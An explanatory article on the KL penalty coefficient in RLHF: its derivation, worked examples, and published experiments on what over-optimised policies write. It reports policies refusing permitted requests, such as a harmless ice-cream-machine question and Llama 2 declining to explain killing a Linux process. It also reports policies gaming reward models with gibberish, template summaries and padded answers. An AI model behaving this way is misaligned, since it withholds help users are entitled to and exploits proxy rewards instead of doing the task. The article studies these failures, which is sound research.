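# The KL coefficient in RLHF: what goes wrong when it is too small or too large

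## What does the KL coefficient control?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its output. In the main stage, a second network scores the model's responses, and training raises that score minus a penalty that grows as the model drifts from its starting version. The KL coefficient, usually written $\beta$, sets the size of that penalty. A penalty of this kind was still the most popular way of restraining RLHF in 2026, according to Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

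### The three stages

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) give the standard account of RLHF in the InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They started with GPT-3, a network trained to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a large body of internet text.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) came first. About 40 contractors wrote examples of good responses, and the model learned to imitate them on some 13,000 prompts.

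For the second stage the contractors compared responses instead of writing them. They ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt, and every ranking broke down into pairs with a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected one $y_l$. A separate network, the reward model, learned to give each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ a score $r(x,y)$ by minimising

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

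If one response scores a point higher than another, the reward model predicts a 73% chance that a labeller will prefer it. A two-point gap means an 88% chance. In a test of several reward models, each correctly predicted the choices of the labellers who had supplied its training data about 72% of the time, and those of other labellers about 70% of the time. Much of the error comes from disagreement among people, since the labellers agreed with one another only about 73% of the time. The score is a proxy reward, which means it approximates the true quality of a response, or what people want from it.

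Reinforcement learning is the third stage. The language model is now called the policy, because it acts as a rule that gives each possible response a probability. The policy writes a response to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm called PPO (proximal policy optimisation) adjusts the policy to make high-scoring responses more probable. Ouyang and colleagues used 31,000 prompts in this stage, with no human labels. Nobody looks at the individual responses, so if the reward model overrates some kind of text, training will make that text more common until something else stops it, which is the purpose of the penalty for drift.

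### Measuring drift

To penalise drift one has to measure it. The yardstick is the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, a frozen copy of the model, usually as it stood after supervised fine-tuning. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the current policy $\pi$ with it. For each possible response, take the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities, then average these logarithms, weighting each response by its probability under the current policy:

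$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\sum_{y}\pi(y\mid x)\,\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

With natural logarithms the result is in nats. It is zero when the two policies are identical and positive otherwise.

Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses. The reference policy gives each a probability of 0.5, and the trained policy gives them 0.9 and 0.1. The KL divergence is $0.9\ln(0.9/0.5)+0.1\ln(0.1/0.5)=0.529-0.161$, or about 0.37 nats. Swapping the two policies in the formula gives 0.51 nats, so the order matters and KL divergence is not strictly a distance.

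RLHF normally uses the reverse KL, which puts the current policy first. As Lambert explains, this direction gives a large penalty when the policy assigns substantial probability to text that the reference policy makes improbable. A policy that always wrote a response with a reference probability of one in a million would have a KL of 13.8 nats. The penalty for narrowing the range of responses is much smaller. In the two-response example, the policy can drop one response completely and have a KL of only $\ln 2$, or 0.69 nats, whereas the KL in the other direction would be infinite.

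The reverse direction is also more practical because it averages over the policy's own responses, which reinforcement learning generates anyway. The sum over all possible responses has too many terms to compute in full. In one early experiment, the policy wrote 24 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,257, which allows roughly $10^{113}$ different continuations. Implementations instead sample some responses from the policy, compute the log ratio for each and average the results. *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* describes this estimate as correct on average but so noisy that it can be negative, which the true divergence never is.

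### The penalised reward

The formula that most later work uses appears in Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*:

$$R(x,y)=r(x,y)-\beta\,\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the policy's response, and $r(x,y)$ is the reward model's score. The fraction is the response's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the reference policy. The average of the fraction's logarithm over the policy's responses is the KL divergence, so training on $R$ maximises the expected proxy reward minus $\beta$ times the divergence. This problem has an exact solution, which the next section covers.

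The coefficient $\beta$ sets how many reward points a response loses per nat of log ratio between the policy and the reference policy. Suppose a response has become ten times as probable as it was under the reference policy, which is a log ratio of 2.3. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) used a coefficient of 0.05 for many of its runs, which would subtract 0.12 points from this response's reward. At $\beta=1$ the response loses 2.3 points, and the reward model would have to rate it very highly to make up for the penalty.

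The effect of $\beta$ depends on the scale of the scores, because $\beta$ sets how much the score must rise to offset each unit of KL divergence. Adding a constant to every score changes nothing, but doubling every score has the same effect on the trade-off as halving $\beta$. To keep the scale consistent, Ziegler and colleagues rescaled their reward model to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 on the starting model's responses. If two projects use different scales, the same coefficient can constrain the model much more tightly in one than in the other.

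The two parts of $R$ reach the policy at different moments. A reward model of the usual kind scores only complete responses. The penalty splits up, because the probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, and the logarithm turns that product into a sum. As the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets it out, each token carries its own share of the penalty and the score arrives at the end. The share of the token in position $t$ is

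$$\beta\,\log\frac{p_t}{q_t},$$

where $p_t$ is the probability that the current policy gives the token, in view of the prompt and the tokens before it, and $q_t$ is the reference policy's probability for the same token. The table works through an invented four-token response with $\beta=0.1$ and a score of 1.5.

| Token | Probability under the policy | Probability under the reference policy | Log ratio | Reward at this token |
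|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.69 | −0.07 |
| Second | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 | 0 |
| Third | 0.20 | 0.40 | −0.69 | +0.07 |
| End marker | 0.50 | 0.10 | 1.61 | 1.5 − 0.16 = 1.34 |

The third token earns a small bonus because the policy now gives it a lower probability than the reference policy does. The penalty for the whole response is 0.16 points. This total also grows with length. A drift of 0.02 nats per token is negligible in a ten-word reply but adds up to 10 nats over 500 tokens, so total divergence is hard to compare between tasks.

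Some implementations put the penalty in the loss, the quantity that the optimiser minimises, instead of in the reward. GRPO, an algorithm common in training models to reason, does this. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) showed in *A Comedy of Estimators* that this choice can determine whether $\beta$ constrains the policy at all. If one moves the plain log ratio from the reward into the loss, its gradient averages to zero, so the penalty adds noise without pulling the policy towards the reference. When they trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems this way, the runs became unstable at coefficients of 0.1 and 1, but training was stable with the same estimate in the reward. GRPO avoids this problem by using a different estimate, which gave stable training in their experiments, although its gradient is not exactly that of the KL divergence.

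### Where the penalty came from, and what it is for

The KL penalty is older than RLHF for large language models. In *Sequence Tutor*, Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) trained a recurrent neural network on melodies, then improved it by reinforcement learning with rules of music theory as the reward. They did not fully trust these hand-written rules, so they kept a frozen copy of the original network and penalised divergence from it, a method borrowed from KL control, a branch of control theory. Their objective divides the reward by a constant $c$ and subtracts the KL divergence. Multiplying this objective by $c$ gives the RLHF objective, with $c$ in place of $\beta$.

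Ziegler and colleagues replaced the hand-written rules with a reward model that learned from human choices. They used it to train GPT-2, a language model with 774 million parameters, to summarise articles and to continue passages in a positive or vividly descriptive style. A year later, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) used the same formula to train models of up to 6.7 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, with the supervised fine-tuned model as the reference policy. InstructGPT then applied the formula to general instructions.

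These papers give three reasons for the penalty. The first is to keep the policy where the reward model is valid. A reward model learns from a limited range of responses, and its scores for very different text are extrapolations. Stiennon and colleagues wanted the penalty to keep the policy's outputs similar to those the reward model had seen. Ziegler and colleagues also addressed this problem by collecting fresh comparisons from the changing policy and retraining the reward model on them. For summaries of Reddit posts, labellers preferred the resulting policy 71% of the time over one trained without the fresh data. On the style tasks, the fresh data made little difference.

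Another reason is variety. Both papers call the penalty an entropy bonus, entropy being a measure of how widely a policy spreads its probability. An identity in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) makes the connection plain:

$$-\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=H(\pi)+\sum_y \pi(y)\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y).$$

The entropy $H(\pi)$ favours spreading probability over many responses, and the sum favours responses that are probable under the reference policy. Jaques and colleagues had already seen that, with the sum alone, the best policy becomes deterministic and always picks the same next note.

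It is open to dispute how much the bonus protects against mode collapse, the concentration of a policy on one or a few kinds of response. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* proves that the best policy under the penalty keeps some probability on every response the reference policy can produce. However, a probability of one in a billion satisfies that theorem, so it rules out very little in practice. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* argues that with a small coefficient, training's target distribution is itself concentrated, whichever direction of KL divergence one uses. The two results are compatible, but the second matters more for choosing $\beta$.

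The last reason for the penalty is to keep the text coherent and on topic. Ziegler and colleagues asked their labellers to judge style, and relied on the reference policy, which had learned from books, to keep the continuation fluent and on the subject of the passage. In such a task, staying somewhat close to the reference policy is part of what people want, while for keeping the reward model accurate it is only a precaution. One coefficient has to serve all three purposes, which may require different values.

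### PPO's own limit

PPO also limits policy changes through clipping, which is easily confused with the KL penalty. In *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), Schulman, Wolski and colleagues designed clipping for simulated robots and Atari games, where a single oversized update can wreck a policy. PPO divides the probability of each action under the new policy by its probability under the policy just before the update. Once that ratio leaves a band around 1, typically 0.8 to 1.2, moving it further in the same direction brings no gain. On seven robot tasks, PPO with clipping averaged 0.82 on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best result scores 1, while PPO without any limit averaged −0.39.

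Clipping compares the policy with a recent copy of itself, and after each round the updated policy becomes the next copy. It limits the speed of change and leaves the total free. A token whose probability rose by a factor of 1.2 in each of twenty rounds would end up 38 times as probable as at the start, without once leaving the band. The reference policy stays where it was, so the KL penalty would count the whole change, a log ratio of 3.6. The notation adds to the confusion, because Schulman and colleagues also describe a version of PPO with a KL term and a coefficient $\beta$, but theirs measures divergence from the recent copy. (Both kinds of coefficient also have adaptive versions, which adjust $\beta$ during training.)

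In RLHF the clipping seems to do little. Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, found that it affected less than 5% of the loss on average and that removing it barely changed learning. They call the penalty for moving away from the reference policy crucial, because without it the model's text loses coherence. He, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF*, likewise distinguish the two restraints. They say that clipping is for stability and the penalty is for preventing reward hacking, which means raising the proxy reward by exploiting its errors. They add that the two can conflict late in training, when the policy has to stay close to both its starting point and its most recent version.

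If $\beta$ is too small, the policy can exploit errors in the reward model and may write degenerate text or lose some of its abilities. If $\beta$ is too large, the policy stays so close to the reference policy that it learns little from the reward. For example, in a GRPO experiment in *PrAg-PO* (2026), a larger coefficient delayed the collapse of training but left accuracy substantially lower.

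## Why do both extremes fail?

For every value of $\beta$, the policy that maximises the penalised objective multiplies the reference policy's probability for each response by a factor that grows exponentially with the proxy reward. When $\beta$ is large, this factor is close to 1 for every response, so the policy barely changes. When $\beta$ is small, the factor becomes enormous for the highest-scoring responses, so the policy produces almost only those, whether or not they are good.

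### Deriving the best policy

The appendix to *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) derives the formula in a few lines. Fix one prompt and leave it out of the notation. The objective is then

$$J(\pi)=\sum_y \pi(y)\left[r(y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right].$$

Because $r(y)=\beta\log e^{r(y)/\beta}$, the score can go inside the logarithm:

$$J(\pi)=-\beta\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}.$$

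The denominator looks like a policy, except that its values need not add up to 1. Dividing them by their sum, $Z=\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$, turns them into a proper policy $\pi^*$, and the objective becomes

$$J(\pi)=\beta\log Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

$Z$ depends on the reference policy, the scores and $\beta$, but not on $\pi$, so training can affect only the second term. That term contains a new KL divergence, which compares the policy with $\pi^*$ and not with the reference policy. This divergence reaches its minimum, zero, only at $\pi=\pi^*$, so the objective has its single maximum there. With the prompt restored,

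$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}.$$

Lambert's *Lecture 10* calls this policy the "reward-tilted reference". Its probabilities are the reference probabilities multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescaled to sum to 1. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that a response with zero probability under the reference policy therefore stays at zero. This gives very little protection in practice, because a language model normally gives every token some probability.

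One can also find the maximum with a Lagrange multiplier, as *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) does. Setting the derivative to zero shows that at the optimum every response has the same reward after subtracting the penalty. A response with a higher score becomes more probable until the penalty on it cancels its advantage.

Often the easiest way to use the formula is to compare two responses, because $Z$ then cancels:

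$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)}=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)}\;e^{(r(y_1)-r(y_2))/\beta}.$$

A one-point lead in score multiplies the odds of the higher-scoring output by 2.7 at $\beta=1$ and by about 22,000 at $\beta=0.1$. *GARDO* (2025), a paper on image-generation models, uses this ratio to explain reward hacking. If two outputs are equally probable under the reference policy, which one becomes more common depends only on the proxy reward. If the proxy reward ranks them in the wrong order, the optimal policy produces the worse one more often.

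### The formula as Bayesian updating

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret the same formula as Bayes' rule for revising beliefs given evidence. The reference policy is the prior, the distribution over responses before accounting for the reward. The factor $e^{r/\beta}$ is the evidence, and $\pi^*$ is the posterior, the revised distribution.

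*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* makes this literal in its appendix. If all scores are zero or below, which can be arranged by subtracting a constant, then $e^{r}$ lies between 0 and 1 and can be treated as the probability that a response meets some standard. For example, if $r$ is the log probability that a text is inoffensive, then $\pi^*$ at $\beta=1$ is the reference policy's distribution conditioned on the text being inoffensive. Lowering $\beta$ gives the evidence more weight.

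On this reading, $\beta$ expresses how far to trust the reward model. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) describes a strong penalty as a modest update. A very weak penalty amounts to taking the reward as absolute truth, which is hardly justified when reward models are about 72% accurate, as InstructGPT's were.

Korbak and colleagues also use the Bayesian view to argue that some penalty is desirable even when the reward is perfect. Without one, the best policy gives all its probability to the top-scoring response, which they consider undesirable even if that response really is the best. They defend keeping a full distribution even for translation and summarization, where people may want a single best output, because it lets one measure the model's uncertainty and because the single most probable output is often poor. This reasonably supports keeping some spread, but it does not show that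 the reference policy has the right amount. They also concede that the Bayesian view offers little guidance on choosing settings such as $\beta$.

The formula is older than both interpretations. Physicists know it as the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution, with $\beta$ as the temperature. According to *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026), Kappen and Todorov had derived it for control problems by 2007, and language model researchers largely rediscovered it.

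### The two limits

As $\beta$ grows, $r/\beta$ shrinks towards zero and $e^{r/\beta}$ towards 1. Every response then keeps its reference probability, so the best policy is the reference policy itself, however good the reward model may be. (A later section works out how fast this happens.)

The ratio above between any response and the highest-scoring one contains the factor $e^{-(r_{\max}-r)/\beta}$. As $\beta$ falls towards zero, this factor goes to zero for every response that scores less than the maximum. In the limit, the best policy gives all its probability to the top-scoring response. If several responses tie for the top score, they share the probability in proportion to their reference probabilities. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) shows this for rewards that are either 0 or 1. True quality affects the result only through the proxy reward, so a response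 with a mistakenly high score does as well as one that deserves it.

Some papers use $\beta$ for what is $1/\beta$ here. In *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026), for instance, $\beta=0$ gives the reference policy and a very large $\beta$ gives pure reward maximisation.

### An example with three responses

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses. The reference policy gives an adequate answer with probability 0.7 and a better one with probability 0.3. One time in a million it writes an exploit, a bad response that the reward model greatly overrates. The proxy rewards are 0, 1 and 5, and the true qualities are 0, 1 and −5.

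At $\beta=0.5$ the three factors are $e^0=1$, $e^2=7.39$ and $e^{10}=22{,}026$. Multiplying them by the reference probabilities gives 0.7, 2.217 and 0.022, which add up to 2.939. Dividing each by this sum gives 23.8%, 75.4% and 0.75%. The same calculation gives the other rows of the table.

| $\beta$ | Adequate answer | Better answer | Exploit | KL from the reference (nats) | Average proxy reward | Average true quality |
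|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 70% | 30% | 0.0001% | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 10 | 67.9% | 32.1% | 0.0002% | 0.001 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| 1 | 46.2% | 53.8% | 0.01% | 0.12 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| 0.5 | 23.8% | 75.4% | 0.75% | 0.51 | 0.79 | 0.72 |
| 1/3 | 7.0% | 60.3% | 32.7% | 4.41 | 2.24 | −1.03 |
| 0.25 | 0.1% | 3.3% | 96.6% | 13.2 | 4.86 | −4.80 |

At $\beta=10$ the policy has hardly changed, and most of the possible improvement is lost. At $\beta=0.25$ it produces almost nothing but the exploit. The best value is very close to 0.5. Below about 0.38, true quality is lower than it was before training.

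The average proxy reward rises in every row, including the disastrous ones. This is true in general, because of a simple property of the formula. Write $q$ for true quality. As the penalty loosens, the averages under $\pi^*$ change at the rates

$$\frac{d\,\mathbb{E}[r]}{d(1/\beta)}=\mathrm{Var}(r),\qquad \frac{d\,\mathbb{E}[q]}{d(1/\beta)}=\mathrm{Cov}(q,r).$$

A variance is never negative, so at the optimum the proxy reward cannot fall as $\beta$ gets smaller, even when true quality does. True quality rises as long as its covariance with the proxy reward is positive, meaning that higher-scoring responses tend to be better. This covariance is measured over the current policy's responses, so it changes with $\beta$. In the example, it is positive when adequate and better answers make up nearly all the output. It reaches zero at about $\beta=0.5$, where the exploit still has less than 1% of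 the probability, and is negative at smaller $\beta$.

An intermediate optimum depends on the reward model being right about common responses and wrong about some high-scoring ones. This plausibly describes many reward models, and a later section looks at measured curves, but other patterns are possible. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) lists four ways true quality may change as optimisation gets stronger. It may rise steadily, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall from the start. If the exploit in the example were as good as its score, the smallest $\beta$ would be best. If there were no exploit and the reward model scored the adequate answer above the better one, any training would do harm.

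### Why the fall can be so sudden

Between $\beta=0.5$ and $\beta=1/3$, the exploit's share rises from under 1% to a third, because its odds against the better answer depend exponentially on $1/\beta$. Under the reference policy, the better answer is 300,000 times as probable as the exploit, but the exploit scores four points more, which multiplies its odds by $e^{4/\beta}$. At $\beta=1$ that factor is only 55. At $\beta=0.5$ it is about 3,000, which still leaves the better answer a hundred times as probable as the exploit, but at $\beta=0.25$ it is 8.9 million. The two responses are equally probable when $e^{4/\beta}=300{,}000$, which gives $\beta=4/\ln 300{,}000$, or about 0.32.

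This threshold depends on the logarithm of the exploit's rarity but directly on the size of the scoring error. If the exploit were a thousand times rarer, at one response in a billion, the threshold would fall only from 0.32 to 0.20. If the exploit scored 9 instead of 5, its lead over the better answer would double, and so would the threshold, to 0.63. One large error in a very rare kind of text can therefore matter more than many small errors in ordinary text.

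Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, analyse a similar case. Their model has one good output and many bad ones, with a combined probability of $\epsilon$, and a judge that scores each bad output $\gamma$ points above the good one. In the notation used here, the bad outputs make up at least half of what the best policy writes once

$$\beta\le\frac{\gamma}{\ln\big((1-\epsilon)/\epsilon\big)}.$$

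They stress that such a reward model can look accurate, because its average error on the reference policy's responses is proportional to $\epsilon$. The same is true in the three-response example, where the correlation between proxy reward and true quality over the reference policy's responses is 0.9998. Testing the reward model on ordinary samples would almost certainly miss the problem.

Reward models have the least data on rare responses, so they can give a bad response the highest score. *Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) illustrates this with three responses whose true rewards are 1, 0 and 0. Labellers compare the first with the second 1,000 times, but the first with the third only once. Because people's choices are noisy, that single comparison has a 27% chance of favouring the third response. If it does, the reward model that best fits the data scores the third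 response infinitely far above the first, because nothing in the data contradicts that result. With a weak enough KL penalty, the policy would then write only the third response, whose true reward is zero. Stopping the reward model's training early reduces this error, since one comparison then shifts the score only slightly, but high scores for unusual text still deserve less trust than high scores for common text.

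### Why real training may not get there

The formula describes the best policy, which a training run may not reach. PPO learns only from responses the policy generates, so training can't reinforce an exploit until the policy has generated it. If training sampled one response for each of InstructGPT's 31,000 prompts, and each response had a one-in-a-million chance of being an exploit, the chance of seeing at least one exploit would be about 3%.

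Rare responses also gain slowly at first. In the simplest form of gradient training, where each response has its own adjustable number, the push on a response is its current probability times the difference between its reward and the average reward. At the start of the example, the push on the exploit is about 45,000 times weaker than the push on the better answer. A run at $\beta=0.25$ that never found the exploit would end up giving the better answer about 96% of the time, with a true quality of 0.96, compared with 0.72 for the best row in the table. A small $\beta$ therefore makes the failure possible but not certain, and a run that stops early or explores little may do better than the formula predicts.

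This may not hold for a language model, because its responses share parameters. *Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) tested it with a very small model that multiplied single-digit numbers. For each prompt, a checker accepted the correct answer and one designated wrong answer, and rewarded them equally. At the exact optimum, two responses with the same reward keep their relative odds from the reference model whatever the value of $\beta$, so the wrong answers' share of all accepted answers should have stayed at about 13%. After gradient training, that share was 2.5% when each of the 64 prompts had its own wrong answer, and averaged 16% when all the prompts had the same one.

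The increase to 16% is within the margin of error, and much of it comes from one run out of ten. At a learning rate three times higher, however, the share rose in all ten runs, by an average of 60 percentage points. Li and colleagues explain that accepting an answer on one prompt makes it more probable on the others too, because the prompts share parameters, while rejecting it makes it less probable on them. An exploit that earns a high score on many prompts can therefore spread faster than its probability on any one of them would suggest.

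Training can also produce less variety than the formula predicts. Dymetman gives an example that has 27 possible three-token sequences and rewards the nine whose first and last tokens match. As $\beta$ goes to zero, the exact optimum spreads its probability over all nine. The policy could not represent that distribution, because its last token could depend only on the middle one. At $\beta=0.1$, gradient training put 97% of the probability on a single sequence.

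## What does a model write when the coefficient is too small?

When $\beta$ is too small, a model writes whatever its reward model overrates, so the failure varies with the reward model. In published experiments, one policy continued every passage with the same string of ungrammatical words, another summarised unrelated Reddit posts as nearly the same complaint, and a third refused to explain how an ice cream machine works. Padded answers and unnecessary lists are more familiar faults, but they also appear under ordinary KL penalties, so they are weaker evidence that $\beta$ is too small.

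### Gibberish, repetition and stray capitals

The clearest example comes from Ziegler and colleagues, who trained GPT-2 to continue passages from books. In this experiment, the reward came from a classifier trained to tell positive Amazon reviews from negative ones, rather than from human judgements. The score was the classifier's log odds that a text was positive, so 0 means even odds and 8 means odds of about 3,000 to 1.

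Without a KL penalty, the policy continued three unrelated passages with the same text, "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!" Both published samples for each passage were identical. The policy's average score was about 8, which corresponds to a 99.97% probability that the text is positive.

The classifier learned from human-written reviews. Words such as "easily" and "instantly" are probably more common in praise than in complaints, so they raise the score. Few customers write "easily" three times in a row, so the classifier had little chance to learn that the repetition makes no sense. A policy can therefore keep repeating such a word for as long as the score rises.

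Even a modest KL penalty would cancel almost all of this text's score. The quoted words are about eleven tokens. If the reference policy gave each token a probability of one in a thousand, a policy that always wrote them would have a log ratio of 76 nats. At $\beta=0.1$ the penalty would be 7.6 points. A fluent, cheerful sentence with a score of 3 and a log ratio of 5 nats would lose only 0.5 points, so its total would be much higher.

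Ziegler and colleagues also tried an entropy bonus, which rewards variety without favouring normal language. They aimed for 30 nats over 24 tokens, or 1.25 nats per token, which is roughly equivalent to choosing among three or four equally likely tokens at each step. The continuations varied, but only among combinations such as "initially initiallyprisingly easilyprisingly Liam!", and all six published samples contain the words "Love this ride instantly". The average score was again about 8. Readable text depends on staying close to the reference policy, which a KL penalty encourages but an entropy bonus does not.

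The policy chooses tokens rather than words, so it can produce fragments such as "prisingly", the end of "surprisingly". This also helps to explain the stray capitals. The tokeniser preserves capitalisation, so "These" and "these" can be separate tokens with separate probabilities. If the capitalised form scores slightly higher, training can make it more probable even in the middle of a sentence, because the reward does not directly account for grammar. This does not explain why the policy came to favour "These" over other words.

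Capitals are not a reliable symptom, however. The over-optimised Reddit summaries described below are entirely in lower case, although they came from models with the same kind of tokeniser. Sometimes a policy gets stuck on a word that happens to be capitalised. In *Lecture 9*, Lambert gives "Javascript, Javascript, Javascript" as an example of how over-optimised early chat models sounded, but he doesn't say what penalty they were trained with.

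With the KL penalty, policies trained on the same classifier wrote grammatical English, but their writing still showed that the reward came from product reviews. In the middle of a confrontation between two characters, one continuation reads "I love this whole room", which sounds more like a hotel review. Labellers preferred a policy trained on human judgements to one trained on the classifier in 77% of cases.

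Fluent text can also be worse than gibberish. A bug in the same project reversed the sign of the reward but kept the pull towards natural language. Labellers had been told to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so the policy learned to write only that, even when the passage it was given was innocent. According to Ziegler and colleagues, reversing the reward alone would usually have produced incoherent text.

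### One complaint for every post

Stiennon and colleagues found a more coherent failure when they over-optimised a Reddit summarisation policy against a reward model with 1.3 billion parameters. The policy had moved about 250 nats from the reference policy. In a 50-token summary, that is 5 nats per token, so a typical token was about 150 times as probable under the trained policy as under the reference policy. At the coefficient of 0.05 that they used for their main policies, the KL penalty for this drift would be 12.5 points.

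One post was about a landlord who had not repaired a fridge. The policy summarised it as "landlord stubbornly postponees gettin fridge repair despite tried reasonable compromise offer???" It described a man who wanted to take up gymnastics as a "dude" who "stubbornly postponees" his hobby. All eight published examples contain the word "despite", a triple question mark, the phrase "negatively effecting", the word "dumbass" and a plea that includes "pls". The misspelling "postponees" appears in four of them.

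Stiennon and colleagues point out that these summaries still give the rough gist of the post. The details are less reliable. In the human-written summary, the would-be gymnast says only that he would like to learn. The policy's summary adds that he is putting it off for logistical reasons and harming his progress "both personally and academically".

The scores are probably high partly because the template suits the data. More than half of the posts came from a single forum about relationships, and about two thirds concerned relationships or relationship advice. Without reading such a post, one could reasonably guess that it contains a complaint about somebody's unreasonable behaviour, a failed compromise and a request for help.

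The swearing and misspelling need another explanation. Stiennon and colleagues had filtered out human summaries with too much profanity before they trained the supervised model. The summaries that labellers compared came largely from models trained on this cleaner text, so the reward model had probably seen very few like these. Its score for a phrase such as "dumbass shitty ass policy" was an extrapolation, and training would have found and reinforced any phrase for which the extrapolation was too high. (The next section covers how people rated the summaries as the policy drifted.)

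### A refusal to a harmless question

In *SuperHF*, Mukobi, Chatain and colleagues (2023) tested a simpler replacement for PPO. The policy writes 16 responses to a prompt, a reward model scores them, and supervised fine-tuning makes the highest-scoring one more probable. A KL penalty limits how far the policy drifts from the original model. The researchers used this method on models derived from LLaMA-7B, an open model from Meta.

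With the coefficient at zero, the policy answered a question about how an ice cream machine dispenses ice cream with "This conversation cannot continue. The content that you've shared violates our community standards." It then wrote several times that it hoped the user would share more suitable content. It gave close variants of this reply to almost every question designed to provoke bad behaviour and to some ordinary questions.

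A stern refusal could raise the score on a large share of these prompts. They came in equal parts from five sources. One consisted of attempts to provoke the model, and another contained many inappropriate questions. Ordinary models scored badly on both. Alpaca, a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions, averaged −3.4 and −3.8 on them, compared with 0.1 on a set of mostly helpful requests.

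The best policy would still refuse only the bad requests, since the reward depends on the prompt as well as the response. But because the model uses the same parameters for every prompt, a response that gets a high reward on many prompts can spread to the rest. With no KL penalty, nothing kept the ice cream answer close to what the original model would have written.

Mukobi and colleagues saw other all-purpose replies. Some claimed to come from the support team of a large technology company, and some ended with irrelevant platitudes. Models also tended to write the user's next message, after which the two sides would thank each other back and forth. The researchers eliminated this exploit without changing $\beta$ by cutting off each response at the first new turn, before the reward model scored it.

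The ice cream reply shows what training without a penalty can produce, but PPO may not behave the same way. In the same paper's PPO runs, low coefficients made training unstable and lowered the reward. The two methods' coefficients are also not comparable, because SuperHF measures the KL divergence in the other direction, with the reference policy first. This difference doesn't matter when the coefficient is zero, because neither method then has a penalty.

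Refusals are also common in models trained with a penalty. Lambert recalls that Llama 2 Chat, which Meta released in 2023, would not explain how to "kill" (stop) a Linux process because it could not help to harm "Linux processes or any other living being". He mostly blames developers' caution at the time rather than RLHF itself. The SuperHF example looks like over-optimisation because the model gave nearly the same answer to many unrelated questions.

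### Longer answers

Verbosity is the most thoroughly measured fault. In *A Long Way to Go* (2023), Singhal, Xu and colleagues trained LLaMA-7B with PPO on general questions, technical questions from Stack Exchange, and dialogue. Their standard coefficient was 0.04, close to the 0.05 used in several other projects, and they also tried 0.12.

| | General questions | Technical questions | Dialogue |
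|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the preferred response was longer | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation between length and reward | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average tokens before PPO | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average tokens after PPO, $\beta=0.04$ | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Average tokens after PPO, $\beta=0.12$ | 120 | 250 | 97 |
| Share of reward gain due to length, $\beta=0.04$ | 98% | 47% | 73% |
| Share of reward gain due to length, $\beta=0.12$ | 85% | 44% | 81% |

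To find how much of the reward gain came from length, they sorted responses into groups 20 tokens wide and compared each group's average reward before and after training. If PPO had improved the answers in other ways, the reward would have risen within each group, but on general questions it hardly did. The technical answers had less room to get longer, because they were already close to the maximum length before training.

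Before PPO, the model answered a question about why adults do not roll out of bed with one sentence about muscle memory. After PPO, it wrote seven sentences, adding safety concerns, medical conditions and the conclusion that staying in bed is mostly "a matter of choice and comfort". Longer answers are not always worse. On a question about which of four mixtures a magnet would separate, the model chose paper cups and plastic cups before PPO. After PPO, it correctly chose iron nails and aluminium nails, then explained at length why the other options were wrong.

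The preference data's bias towards longer responses was mild compared with the correlation between length and score in the reward models. To find out why, Singhal and colleagues tracked a reward model's predictions on individual comparisons during training. Most predictions stayed at low confidence, and the confident ones, including those that were wrong, usually favoured the longer response. Length was easy to learn and the data had few other clear patterns, so length came to dominate the scores.

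They then replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded only length, up to a target. Language models standing in for human judges preferred the resulting policies to the starting model in 56% of comparisons on general questions, 59% on technical questions and 64% on dialogue. With the real reward models, the figures were 58%, 58% and 63%. The judges may favour long answers, but that cannot fully explain the results, because picking the longest of eight responses from the starting model won only 48%, 57% and 52% of comparisons.

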